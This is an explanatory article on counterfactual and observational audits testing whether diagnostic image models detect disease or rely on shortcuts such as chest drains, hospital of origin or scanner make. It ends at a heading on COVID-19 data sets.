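# Counterfactual tests of whether diagnostic AI tracks disease or its appearance

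## What it means to track a disease rather than its appearance

A diagnostic model is a program that takes a medical image or a written case history and returns a diagnosis. Image classifiers take an image, such as a chest X-ray, and return a score for each condition on a fixed list. Vision-language models take an image and a written question and answer in text. Developers train both kinds on past cases and test them on cases held back from training. A good test score means that the model's answers match the labels on those cases, but the match may not come from the disease itself, since a picture of a diseased organ contains much else. Counterfactual tests try to identify the cause by comparing the model's answers on two versions of a case that differ in one named factor, such as the lesion, its surroundings or one line of the history.

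A well-known example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, an emergency in which air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. A radiologist reviewing the classifier's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. In the test set, 80% of the positive cases had a drain, and the classifier did much better on those than on the rest. It had learned, at least in part, to report a collapsed lung when the X-ray showed a drain. The classifier was therefore weakest on the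 patients who most needed the diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a drained one is usually benign.

### Disease, signs and what comes with them

A disease is the pathological process in the body, whether or not it causes symptoms or shows on an image. Medicine has often classified diseases by their signs and symptoms instead. *The Infectious Disease Ontology in the age of COVID-19*, which describes a standard vocabulary for medical data, argues against this practice on the grounds that a single disease can produce many different symptoms. The vocabulary defines a disease as a disposition to undergo certain pathological processes. *Representing Dental Caries and Dysbiosis within the Oral Microbiome* applies this definition to cancer, describing it as the disposition of cells to multiply without control, invade the surrounding tissue and spread. The definition does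 not mention a lump or a shadow on a mammogram.

A sign is a visible or reported feature that the disease causes, such as a mass, a pale patch on a chest X-ray or a cough. A companion feature often occurs with the disease in the data but is not a sign of it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists several that models have relied on, including the hospital that took a chest X-ray, the make of an MRI scanner, surgeons' ink marks beside a skin lesion and the letters that mark left and right on a film. The drain is also a companion feature, though a less clear case than the letters, because a collapsed lung does lead to a drain, through a doctor's decision to insert one. The patient has the disease before the drain goes in, and the drain often stays in after the lung has filled again.

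A look-alike is a different condition, or a harmless variant, that produces nearly the same signs as the disease. For instance, a radial scar in the breast is benign but can make a star-shaped pattern on a mammogram much like that of many cancers.

A shortcut is a companion feature or other unreliable cue that a model uses in place of evidence of the disease. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, defined shortcuts more generally as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the shapes changed corners, because it had learned their positions.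 Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have solved the original task, and no test on pictures from the same source can distinguish these rules.

A star-shaped pattern is real evidence of cancer, but not enough to diagnose it, so a model that calls every such pattern cancer is not quite taking a shortcut in this sense. A model can go wrong by relying on companion features or by relying on signs that look-alikes share, and a test for one fault may miss the other.

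### Measures of accuracy

Accuracy in diagnosis means agreement with a reference standard, the procedure whose result counts as the truth about the disease. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015). It may be a biopsy (a tissue sample examined under a microscope), years of follow-up or a reading by experts.

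Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Both depend on the cut-off chosen for the model's score. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

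These figures depend on more than the model. Bossuyt and colleagues note that sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting and with how the reference standard is defined. They also warn that a study whose only controls are healthy people may misjudge how the test will perform in a clinic, where many people without the disease have another condition.

### Four combinations of disease and signs

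Disease may be present or absent, and so may its signs, which gives four kinds of case. A breast screening trial in Malmö, Sweden, gives an idea of how common each is. Between 2010 and 2015, 14,848 women in the trial had both an ordinary mammogram and tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in layers. This screening found 137 cancers. Another 81 were found later, 22 before the next screening round and 59 during it.

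In *Cancers not detected in one-view breast tomosynthesis screening*, Johnson, Ikeda and colleagues (2024) re-examined the images of the 89 cancers that the tomosynthesis readers had not found. These were the 81 above and eight that only the ordinary mammogram had revealed. The reviewers knew the outcome and had the later images, but they still saw nothing or almost nothing on tomosynthesis for 46 of the 89. The other 43 showed either a minimal sign or something that should have led to a recall. In *False-positive recalls in the prospective Malmö Breast Tomosynthesis Screening Trial*, Johnson, Olinder and colleagues (2023) counted 514 women whom the trial had recalled but in whom further examination found no cancer. Of these, 75 were recalled for symptoms alone and 439 for something on the image.

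| Disease | Signs on the image | Example | Women in the Malmö trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Visible cancer: a star-shaped mass that proves malignant | 137 cancers found at screening |
| Present | Absent | Invisible cancer: a tumour that surfaces later and that reviewers cannot find on the earlier image | 46 on tomosynthesis, two of which the ordinary mammogram had shown |
| Absent | Present | Benign look-alike: a radial scar | 439 recalls for an image finding |
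| Absent | Absent | Healthy tissue | About 14,100 with neither a recall nor a cancer |

The cells of the table are less distinct than they look. Of the 46 invisible cancers, 33 were found only at the next screening round, and some of those may not have existed when the first image was made. Radiologists also disagree about whether a sign is present. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women whose cancers appeared between screenings. As a group, they found nothing that called for further examination in 82 of the women, but in 42 of those 82, at least one radiologist had at first given a grade of 3 or more on a five-point scale of suspicion.

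The star-shaped pattern can appear with or without cancer. It was the main feature of 88 of the 129 cancers that the Malmö readers found by tomosynthesis. It also led to 137 of the false-positive recalls, of which 109 were for normal breast tissue and 16 for radial scars.

A model might respond to what distinguishes cancer from everything else, or to anything that looks like cancer. Both hypotheses predict correct answers on visible cancers and healthy tissue. They predict different answers on look-alikes, but an ordinary test set contains few of those. Suppose a program could not tell cancer from look-alikes such as radial scars, and flagged all 137 cancers found at screening in Malmö along with all 439 false alarms. Scored against the screen-detected cancers, its sensitivity would be 100% and its specificity about 97%, because healthy women far outnumber the look-alikes.

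If a tumour leaves no trace in the pixels, no image model can respond to it, however well it has learned what cancer is. For a program that has only the image, tracking the disease can therefore only mean responding to the evidence that the disease leaves there. That evidence might include traces too faint for a human reader, and Subelack and colleagues looked for these with a commercial mammography program that scores each case from 0 to 100. Among women with breast cancer, the 82 mammograms without visible abnormalities averaged 23, and the 37 in which radiologists had found something averaged 54. Of the 82, 13.4% scored 50 or more, and the paper gives the same figure for women without breast cancer. At that cut-off, then, the program did not separate invisible cancers from healthy breasts, although Subelack and colleagues interpret the 13.4% among the 82 as a sign that it picks up risk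 where radiologists see nothing.

### What shapes a medical image

The relations between disease, signs and companion features form a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) drew such graphs for several diagnostic tasks in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. In the main path here, disease causes signs, and signs shape the image. The hospital also shapes the image through its procedures and patients, the scanner through resolution and contrast, and treatment by leaving drains, implants and scars.

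A model can learn to rely on these other causes because they correlate with the disease. Treatment correlates with it because patients are treated for the disease, and the choice of hospital does because some hospitals see far more cases than others. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on its scans. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions, though it had learned little about pneumonia itself, and it performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

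Castro and colleagues find a label's place in the causal graph by asking whether the label could change if someone edited the image before it was assigned. If it could, the image is one of the label's causes. A radiologist's outline of a brain tumour could change if the pixels did, so it lies downstream of the image. A laboratory's finding of melanoma in a skin sample would stay the same, because the pathologist examines the tissue and doesn't need the photograph. The biopsy result therefore stands in for the disease itself, upstream of the image. A model trained on tumour outlines learns to reproduce the way those particular radiologists drew them.

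The same thought experiment shows a limit on what edited images can prove. Erasing a tumour from a scan changes what a radiologist would report but not the patient's tissue. The edited image has a known appearance, but there is no biopsy to confirm whether the patient it seems to show has the disease.

Doctors biopsy only lesions that already look suspicious, so there is also an arrow from the image to the decision to biopsy, and from that decision to whether the case enters the data set. Castro and colleagues note that a collection of biopsied skin lesions therefore does not represent skin lesions in general. It has many cases in the cells for visible cancers and benign look-alikes, but hardly any in the two cells without signs.

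### Labels from reports and labels from tissue

In most large collections of chest X-rays, software produces the labels by searching radiologists' original reports for the names of conditions and for phrases that rule them out. The labels are not based on biopsies or new expert readings. A report depends on the image, the patient's history, earlier scans, blood tests, and what the referring doctor needed to know. A model trained on such labels learns at best what a radiologist saw and thought worth reporting.

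Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, measured how closely labels taken from radiology reports match labels taken from the images. For 500 chest X-ray studies, they compared the majority vote of five radiologists who saw only the images with the labels of a radiologist who saw only the summary section of each report. Averaged over eight labels, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they counted uncertain entries.

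Some of this gap comes from the labelling rules. For example, the report reader marked only the most specific condition and left the broader ones blank. Other disagreements come from how radiologists write reports. In 49 studies the report was positive for fluid in the lungs and the image was not, often because the radiologist was comparing with an earlier scan and wrote that the fluid was "nearly resolved". In 101 studies the image showed an enlarged heart but the report label was negative. In intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays, radiologists often mention an enlarged heart only if it has changed. Agreement was highest by a clear margin for support devices such as tubes and lines, with a kappa of 0.74. In these data, the label for a common group of companion features was more reliable than the label for any of the diseases.

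Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, visually checked 50 images from each class in ChestX-ray14. In the collapsed-lung (pneumothorax) class, images with a chest drain often showed no other feature of the condition, probably because the treatment had worked. The label was defensible as a description of the patient, who was being treated for a pneumothorax, but the lung in the image looked normal. Oakden-Rayner asks what a model could learn from such images "other than the appearance of chest tubes". Among the positive cases without a drain, only 60% showed a collapsed lung. The emphysema class mixed up two conditions with similar names, and 86% of its cases had subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin, rather than the lung disease. When the test labels come from the same software as the training labels, a model can reproduce all these errors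 and still score well.

Researchers now often add better labels for part of their work. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites these label problems as its reason for repeating its main result on a collection in which a radiologist outlined every collapsed lung. Companion features may have no labels. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), which also uses the drain as its test case, had to train a second classifier to find the drains in CheXpert, a widely used collection from Stanford.

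A reference standard based on tissue diagnosis still depends on human readers if they decide who gets one. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on the screening images of 115,973 women in the United Kingdom. Human readers had found 876 cancers at that screening. Another 336 appeared before the next screening, and 789 were found at it. For the first 876 cancers, the system had a sensitivity of 0.913 and an AUC of 0.978. With the same model and images, its sensitivity over the full 39 months of follow-up was 0.541, because it caught about 800 of the first 876 cancers but only a quarter of the later ones. The lower figure somewhat understates the system's performance, since some of the later cancers may not have begun to grow when the images were taken, and the first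 human reader's sensitivity was only 0.437 by the same count. The higher figure overstates it, because a cancer was counted only if someone had already seen signs of it.

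## What a counterfactual pair can show, and how it is scored

What a counterfactual test reveals depends on where the change to the case falls in the chain from disease to signs to image.

### Changing the disease, its signs or its companions

In causal analysis, an intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. It leaves those causes unchanged, but the variable's effects respond as usual. Castro and colleagues place the patient's true anatomy between the disease and the image. Nobody observes this anatomy directly, and the image measures it imperfectly.

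A disease-level intervention changes the disease process itself. If a patient's lung had never collapsed, the X-ray would show neither the sign (air around the lung) nor the companion feature (a drain inserted to treat the collapse), because both are effects of the disease. A sign-level intervention changes the visible or reported feature but not the disease process. The usual method for images is inpainting, in which software fills a chosen region, such as the outline of a tumour, with content that fits its surroundings. A companion-level intervention changes something that accompanies the disease, for instance by painting out the drain. It can also alter the look of the whole image. For example, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator built on an assumed causal graph to redraw X-rays as if they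 came from another scanner.

An image edit can change signs and companion features but never the disease, because it leaves the patient's tissue as it was. An edit may also fail to change all the signs. A tumour can displace the surrounding tissue, for example, and erasing the tumour from the image leaves that tissue displaced. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) warn in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* that an erasure may leave behind part of the lesion or its secondary signs.

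The wording of the question decides whether an edit changes the correct answer. If someone erases a polyp from a colonoscopy image, the answer to "Is there a polyp in this image?" changes from yes to no, but the answer to "Does this patient have a polyp?" is still yes. A test on erased lesions can therefore measure whether a model responds to the signs of a disease. Testing whether it can tell the disease from a look-alike requires real cases with a reference standard, or a simulation that generates images from a known disease.

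### The three steps of a counterfactual

What would this patient's image have looked like without the disease? The question is a counterfactual, because it concerns one individual and something that did not happen. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave such questions a precise meaning with the structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable arises from its causes and from unobserved noise. The noise stands for everything else that makes one patient differ from another. In *The Mathematics of Causal Inference* (2013), Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps:

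1. Abduction: infer the noise from what is known about the individual.
2. Action: replace the equation for the variable in question with the chosen value.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome from the altered equations and the noise found in step 1.

Suppose the brightness of a patch of lung on an X-ray follows the equation B = 100 + 40D + U, where D is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not, and the noise U averages zero. A patient with pneumonia has a brightness of 152. Abduction gives U = 152 − 140 = 12. Action sets D to 0, and prediction gives 100 + 0 + 12 = 112. The average for people without pneumonia is 100, but this patient would have had 112 because the extra 12 comes from something other than the disease, perhaps a heavier build. Keeping the noise fixed makes the result a second version of the same case rather than a typical healthy X-ray.

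With one known equation, abduction is a subtraction. A real image has many pixels and no known equation, so the software has to work backwards from the image to the noise that could have produced it. For this reason, *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* describes abduction as the most computationally intensive of the three steps. Inpainting skips abduction and fills the gap with tissue that looks plausible next to its surroundings but may differ from what this patient would have had there.

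### Why data cannot settle the individual case

Even unlimited data may not determine the right equations. In a standard example, a cause X (say, a disease) and an effect Y (a faint streak on the image) each take the value 0 or 1, and U is a hidden fair coin toss. In one model, Y = U, so X has no effect. In the other, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they match.

| Disease (X) | Hidden coin (U) | Streak if Y = U | Streak if Y = X xor U |
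|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, half the people with the disease have the streak, and so do half the people without it. An experimenter who could give people the disease or take it away would still see the streak in half of each group, so no experiment on X can distinguish the models. They do make different predictions about a patient who has both the disease and the streak. If Y = U, the coin must have come up 1, and the streak would still be there without the disease. If Y = X xor U, the coin must have come up 0, and the streak would vanish without the disease.

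Emadi (2026) proves in *The Causal Description Gap* that experiments of this type, which set variables to fixed values and record the resulting distribution, cannot tell the two models apart, however many are run. Each additional pair of variables built the same way doubles the number of models that fit the same results. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a version, borrowed from Pearl, in which a player bets on a coin toss. The player wins by guessing correctly in one model and whenever the coin lands heads, whatever the guess, in the other. Every strategy wins half the time in both models, but only in the first would a losing player have won by guessing differently.

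Clinical trials have the same limit. If equal proportions of patients die with and without a treatment, the treatment may have done nothing, or it may have killed some patients and saved as many others. Pearl points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that no one can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

The uncertainty is smaller where the cause has a strong effect. In *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) derive the full range of models that fit a given set of results when cause and effect are both yes-or-no variables and have no hidden common cause. In the coin example, the streak could depend on the disease in anywhere from 0 to 100% of people. If a sign instead appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, then by the same formula it would change with the disease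 in at least 80% of people (the difference between the two rates) and possibly in all of them. Gresele and colleagues also show that data on a second cause can narrow the range, even if no study has measured both causes together.

An image generator meant to show the same patient without the disease therefore relies partly on assumptions that its training data cannot confirm. The diagnostic model, unlike the patient, can be observed in both conditions, because a tester can run it on both images and record both answers. A counterfactual pair can thus show directly how the model responds to those two images, but it is uncertain whether the second image accurately shows the patient without the disease. Some models also give different answers when the same input is repeated. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026),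 an audit of eight systems, found that one language model changed 0.7% of its answers when it received the same question again.

### The information limit

Suppose 100 breast masses look exactly alike in everything a model receives, and biopsy finds cancer in 30 of them. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, so it must give all 100 the same answer. It is right 70 times if it answers "benign" and 30 times if it answers "malignant", so its accuracy on these masses cannot exceed 70%. Guessing at random does not help, because a program that calls a random share q of the masses malignant gets 70 − 40q right on average, which is highest when q is zero.

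The best answer is a probability of 30%. Suppose each answer is penalized by the squared difference between the stated probability of cancer, p, and the outcome, counted as 1 for cancer and 0 for a benign mass. The average penalty is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is smallest at p = 0.3, where it equals 0.21. It is 0.25 for an answer of 50% and 0.30 for a confident "benign" (p = 0). The most accurate yes-or-no rule, which is to always answer "benign", would also be useless in a clinic because it misses all 30 cancers.

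More information can raise the limit. Suppose the model also receives each patient's age, and that 26 of the 40 older patients have cancer but only 4 of the 60 younger ones do. A model that calls every older patient's mass malignant and every younger patient's mass benign is then right for 26 + 56 = 82 of the 100 patients. A higher-resolution image or an earlier scan might also raise the limit. Shrinking an image before the model receives it can lower the limit by removing the only detail that distinguished two conditions.

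The limit matters for tests that use the pattern "same signs, different disease". If a cancer and a benign look-alike produce identical inputs, every deterministic model gets one of the two right, so a score of 50% doesn't measure its skill. Such a pair fairly tests whether a model can tell the two apart only if some usable evidence differs between them. Expert readers can show that such evidence exists by doing better than chance on the same inputs. Their failure to do so is weaker evidence that none exists, because a program might detect traces that people overlook.

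When the two cases in a pair don't differ in any usable evidence, a tester can still check whether the model's probabilities are calibrated. For example, about 30% of the cases given a 30% probability of disease should turn out to have it. This check needs groups with different rates of disease, because a model that always gives the overall average is calibrated without having learned anything about individual cases. A tester can also check whether the model refers the case for a biopsy or another examination instead of choosing a diagnosis that the image cannot support.

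### Label-changing and invariance pairs

In a label-changing pair, the two versions of an image have different correct answers. For example, if the question is whether the image shows a tumour, the pair could be a scan with a tumour and the same scan with the tumour erased. In an invariance pair, the correct answer stays the same, as when someone paints out a chest drain but leaves the collapsed lung visible.

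Neither type of pair is a sufficient test alone. A model that always answers "present" passes every invariance pair that shows the disease, and a model that changes its answer whenever anything in the input changes passes every label-changing pair. To pass both types, a model must change its answer when the relevant feature changes and keep it when only other features change.

The second requirement goes beyond accuracy on the original data. Castro and colleagues describe a diagnostic model's aim as estimating the probability of the label given the image. In a hospital where most collapsed lungs already have a drain, the drain does raise that probability, so a model that uses it may be making the best prediction available. The argument for invariance is that the link between drains and collapsed lungs depends on local practice and fails for untreated patients. This argument is strongest when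 the image plainly shows the collapse, because the drain then adds little information.

Erasing a lesion by inpainting can also leave traces, such as a smooth patch or a faint edge, and a model might answer "absent" because of them. For each erasure, Gurram and colleagues therefore make a control edit on a separate copy of the image, using the same tool to fill a region of the same shape elsewhere and leaving the lesion untouched. The original and control images form an invariance pair, and the erased and control images form a label-changing pair in which both images have been edited with the same tool.

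Pairs can also be made without editing. Lotfinia and colleagues keep the question fixed and replace the whole X-ray with another patient's. The replacement has either the same label for the finding in question, which makes an invariance pair, or the opposite label, which makes a label-changing pair. A model can't use editing traces to find the answer, but the two X-rays differ in much more than one factor.

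### The paired discrimination score

The paired discrimination score combines the results on erased images and control edits:

score = rate of "absent" on erased images − rate of "absent" on control edits

The correct answer on an erased image is "absent", so the rate of "absent" answers on these images is the model's specificity on edited images. A control edit leaves the lesion in place, so the rate of "absent" answers there is 1 minus the model's sensitivity. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives specificity + sensitivity − 1, the Youden index. It is 1 for a model that is always right and 0 for a model whose answers are unrelated to the lesion. Gurram and colleagues call their version the evidence sensitivity gap.

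Suppose a model answers "absent" on 50 of 100 erased images and on 12 of 100 control edits. Its score is 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38. The table compares this model with other hypothetical models.

| Model | "Absent" on 100 erased images | "Absent" on 100 control edits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50 | 12 | 0.38 |
| Always answers "present" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers "absent" | 100 | 100 | 0 |
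| Answers "absent" at any trace of editing | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Overlooks half of all lesions | 88 | 50 | 0.38 |
| Always right | 100 | 0 | 1 |

The control edit removes the effect of editing from the score. If the model in the example had answered "absent" on 5 of the 100 original images, comparing originals with erased images would give 0.45. But the control edits would have raised the number from 5 to 12, so 0.07 of that difference would come from the editing and 0.38 from the loss of the lesion. This subtraction assumes that editing has the same effect whether it replaces a lesion or ordinary tissue. It would be wrong if, for example, the software left a more obvious patch where it replaced a lesion.

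The table shows that two models with the same score can behave very differently. The model that misses half of all lesions would be much more dangerous in practice than the one in the first row. Gurram and colleagues therefore report the share of lesion images the model answers correctly beside every score.

The score is also a net figure. In the example, if the 12 cases with "absent" on the control edit are all among the 50 with "absent" on the erased image, the model is right on both versions in 38 cases. If none are, it is right on both in 50 cases but wrong on both in another 12, where it reports the lesion only after it has been erased. The tester has both answers for every case and can count how many the model gets right or wrong on both versions.

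Gurram and colleagues count a referral, in which the model declines to decide, the same as an answer of "absent", so a model could earn the 50 in the example with 20 answers of "absent" and 30 referrals. They also treat "absent" as the correct answer for every erased image, whether or not the erasure worked. If 20 of 100 erasures had left the lesion visible, a model that read every image correctly would score only 0.80.

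### Scoring only the cases first answered correctly

Some tests score a pair only if the model answered correctly on the original image. Lotfinia and colleagues do this for their main measures to find out how many of a system's correct answers depended on the X-ray. They record the share of those answers that change when they replace the X-ray with one that has the opposite label, and subtract the share that change when the replacement has the same label. Each case has one replacement with the finding and one without, so the difference again equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, calculated from the answers to the replacement X-rays.

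One drawback is that each system is tested on a different set of cases. In their audit, the number of cases ranged from 731 to 1,337, and the mix differed too. A model that answered yes to every question was tested only on cases in which the finding was present, because those were the only ones it had got right.

Scoring only the cases a model first answered correctly also hides the lesions it never found. Suppose two models are tested on 100 lesions, control edits change none of their answers, and a lesion they miss gets "absent" in every version. Model A finds 90 lesions and switches to "absent" for 45 of them after erasure, or 50%. Model B finds only the 20 most obvious and switches for 18, or 90%, so it looks far better. Over all 100 cases, A answers "absent" on 55 erased images and 10 control edits, for a score of 0.45. B answers "absent" on 98 erased images and 80 control edits, for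 a score of 0.18.

Readers can see such a reversal if a paper reports results for all cases beside those for the selected cases. Lotfinia and colleagues report both, and in their audit the same systems were found to use the image whether all cases were counted or only the selected ones.

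## Audits of ordinary hospital data

Hospital archives include some patients who have a disease without the features that usually accompany it, and others who have those features without the disease. The archives contain no counterfactual pairs, so an observational audit compares a model's performance across these groups instead. It needs no edited images, and much of the early evidence that diagnostic models rely on shortcuts came from such audits.

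### Stratifying, matching and reweighting

The auditor picks a companion feature that the model might rely on, such as a chest drain, and identifies which patients in the test set have it. The labels can come from hospital records, a radiologist's review of the images or a second classifier. The auditor then splits the test set by that feature and recomputes the model's accuracy within each part, or stratum. Since all patients in a stratum are alike in whether they have a drain, the drain cannot help the model tell which of them are sick.

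Take a test set with 200 collapsed lungs, 160 of them with a drain, and 800 patients without a collapsed lung (the controls), 40 of whom have a drain for another reason, such as fluid around the lung. A program that only detects drains would get these results:

| Patients | With a drain | Without a drain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 160, all flagged | 40, none flagged | Sensitivity 80% |
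| No collapsed lung | 40, all flagged | 760, none flagged | Specificity 95% |

Within each of the two strata, the program gives everyone the same answer, so sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is zero in both, even though the overall figures look respectable.

Matching and reweighting produce one corrected figure for the whole test set. In matching, the auditor pairs each patient with the disease with a control who has the same companion features. Only 40 controls in the example have a drain, so matching yields at most 40 pairs with drains and 40 without. On those 80 pairs, the program's sensitivity and specificity are both 50%, the same as guessing.

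Reweighting keeps all 1,000 patients but counts some more heavily than others, so that drains are equally common among patients with and without the disease. For half of each group to have drains, each control with a drain must count 10 times and each control without one about 0.53 times. Sensitivity and specificity are again 50%. But the specificity now depends heavily on the 40 controls with drains, and by the usual formula the 800 weighted controls give an estimate about as precise as one from 152 unweighted controls.

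### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

The pneumonia classifier described by Geirhos and colleagues, which could recognise a hospital by a metal token, comes from an audit of this type. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to labels taken from radiologists' reports, pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, and its labelling software also counted cases in which the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

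A classifier trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both hospitals combined. Its AUC was much lower within each hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. On the Indiana images, which were not used in training, its AUC was 0.815.

The combined AUC can exceed the AUC at either hospital because it is based on pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without, and most pairs here mix the two hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the others did, so in about 73% of pairs the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. To reach 0.931 overall, the classifier must have ranked nearly all of these mixed pairs correctly, which it could have done by recognising the hospital alone. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave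 an AUC of 0.861.

The Mount Sinai patients may also have had more obvious pneumonia, which would make the mixed pairs easier even for a reader who relied only on signs of disease. To help separate the two explanations, Zech and colleagues put together five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

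| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the classifiers did on the two training hospitals, regardless of which had the higher pneumonia rate. All four classifiers trained on unbalanced data did worse in Indiana than the one trained on balanced data. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is what one would expect if the classifiers had learned to use the hospital as a shortcut.

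Training and testing a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another classifier correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set from Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could also use the department as a shortcut.

### Hip fractures and 19 other variables

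In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) extended the audit to many companion features at once. They gathered 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals, of which 3% showed a fracture, along with five facts about each patient and 14 about the hospital's handling of the case, such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order. From the image alone, their classifiers predicted all 19 variables better than chance, and the model of scanner almost perfectly. The fracture classifier had an AUC of 0.78, while a model given only the hospital variables reached 0.89.

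To find out what the fracture classifier was using, the researchers kept the 207 fracture images in the test set and chose controls by different rules. Exact matches are rare with so many variables, so they used a similarity score to pick the closest unused control for each fracture.

| Choice of controls | AUC of the image classifier |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
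| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on all of these and the hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the classifier did no better than guessing once the controls were matched to the fracture patients on every recorded variable. An audit that matched only on age and sex, as some earlier studies had done, would have missed this.

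Matching makes the controls harder to distinguish from fracture patients, since many of them had also fallen or had doctors who wanted an urgent scan. But their hips are unbroken, so a model that detects fractures should still be able to tell the difference. A hip-fracture model developed in Adelaide by Gale and colleagues could do so. When Badgeley and colleagues reanalysed its results, its AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, which made the test less demanding, but the high AUC with matched controls suggests that shortcuts explain little of the model's performance.

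Differences in design and data may explain why the two models differed. The Adelaide model first located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. About 12% of its cases had fractures. The Mount Sinai classifier received the whole X-ray at 299 by 299 pixels, and its final stage saw only ten numbers that summarised the image. Such compression may erase a fine fracture line, but it preserves the general look that a scanner gives its images. The classifier also had only 572 fracture images to learn from, which gave it little chance of learning subtler features.

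A shortcut that predicts well can still mislead a doctor who uses the model's score as new evidence. If the score already reflects the patient's age and recent fall, a doctor who then adjusts for them counts them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The combined score had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and details together. The loss is small, but AUC measures only how well patients are ranked, so it would not show whether double counting had made the probabilities too extreme.

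### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

In Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' audit of a classifier for collapsed lungs, the AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Label errors, rather than reliance on drains, could account for much of the 0.17 difference. If only 60% of the positive cases without a drain really show a collapsed lung, as in Oakden-Rayner's visual check, the other 40% look like controls, and even a perfect reader would rank them above a control only half the time. That reader's AUC on these cases would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, barely above the classifier's 0.77.

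The 0.94 is harder to explain without a shortcut. Many of the drained lungs already looked normal, so a classifier that relied on signs of collapse should have scored lower on these cases.

### COVID-19 and data sets with no overlap

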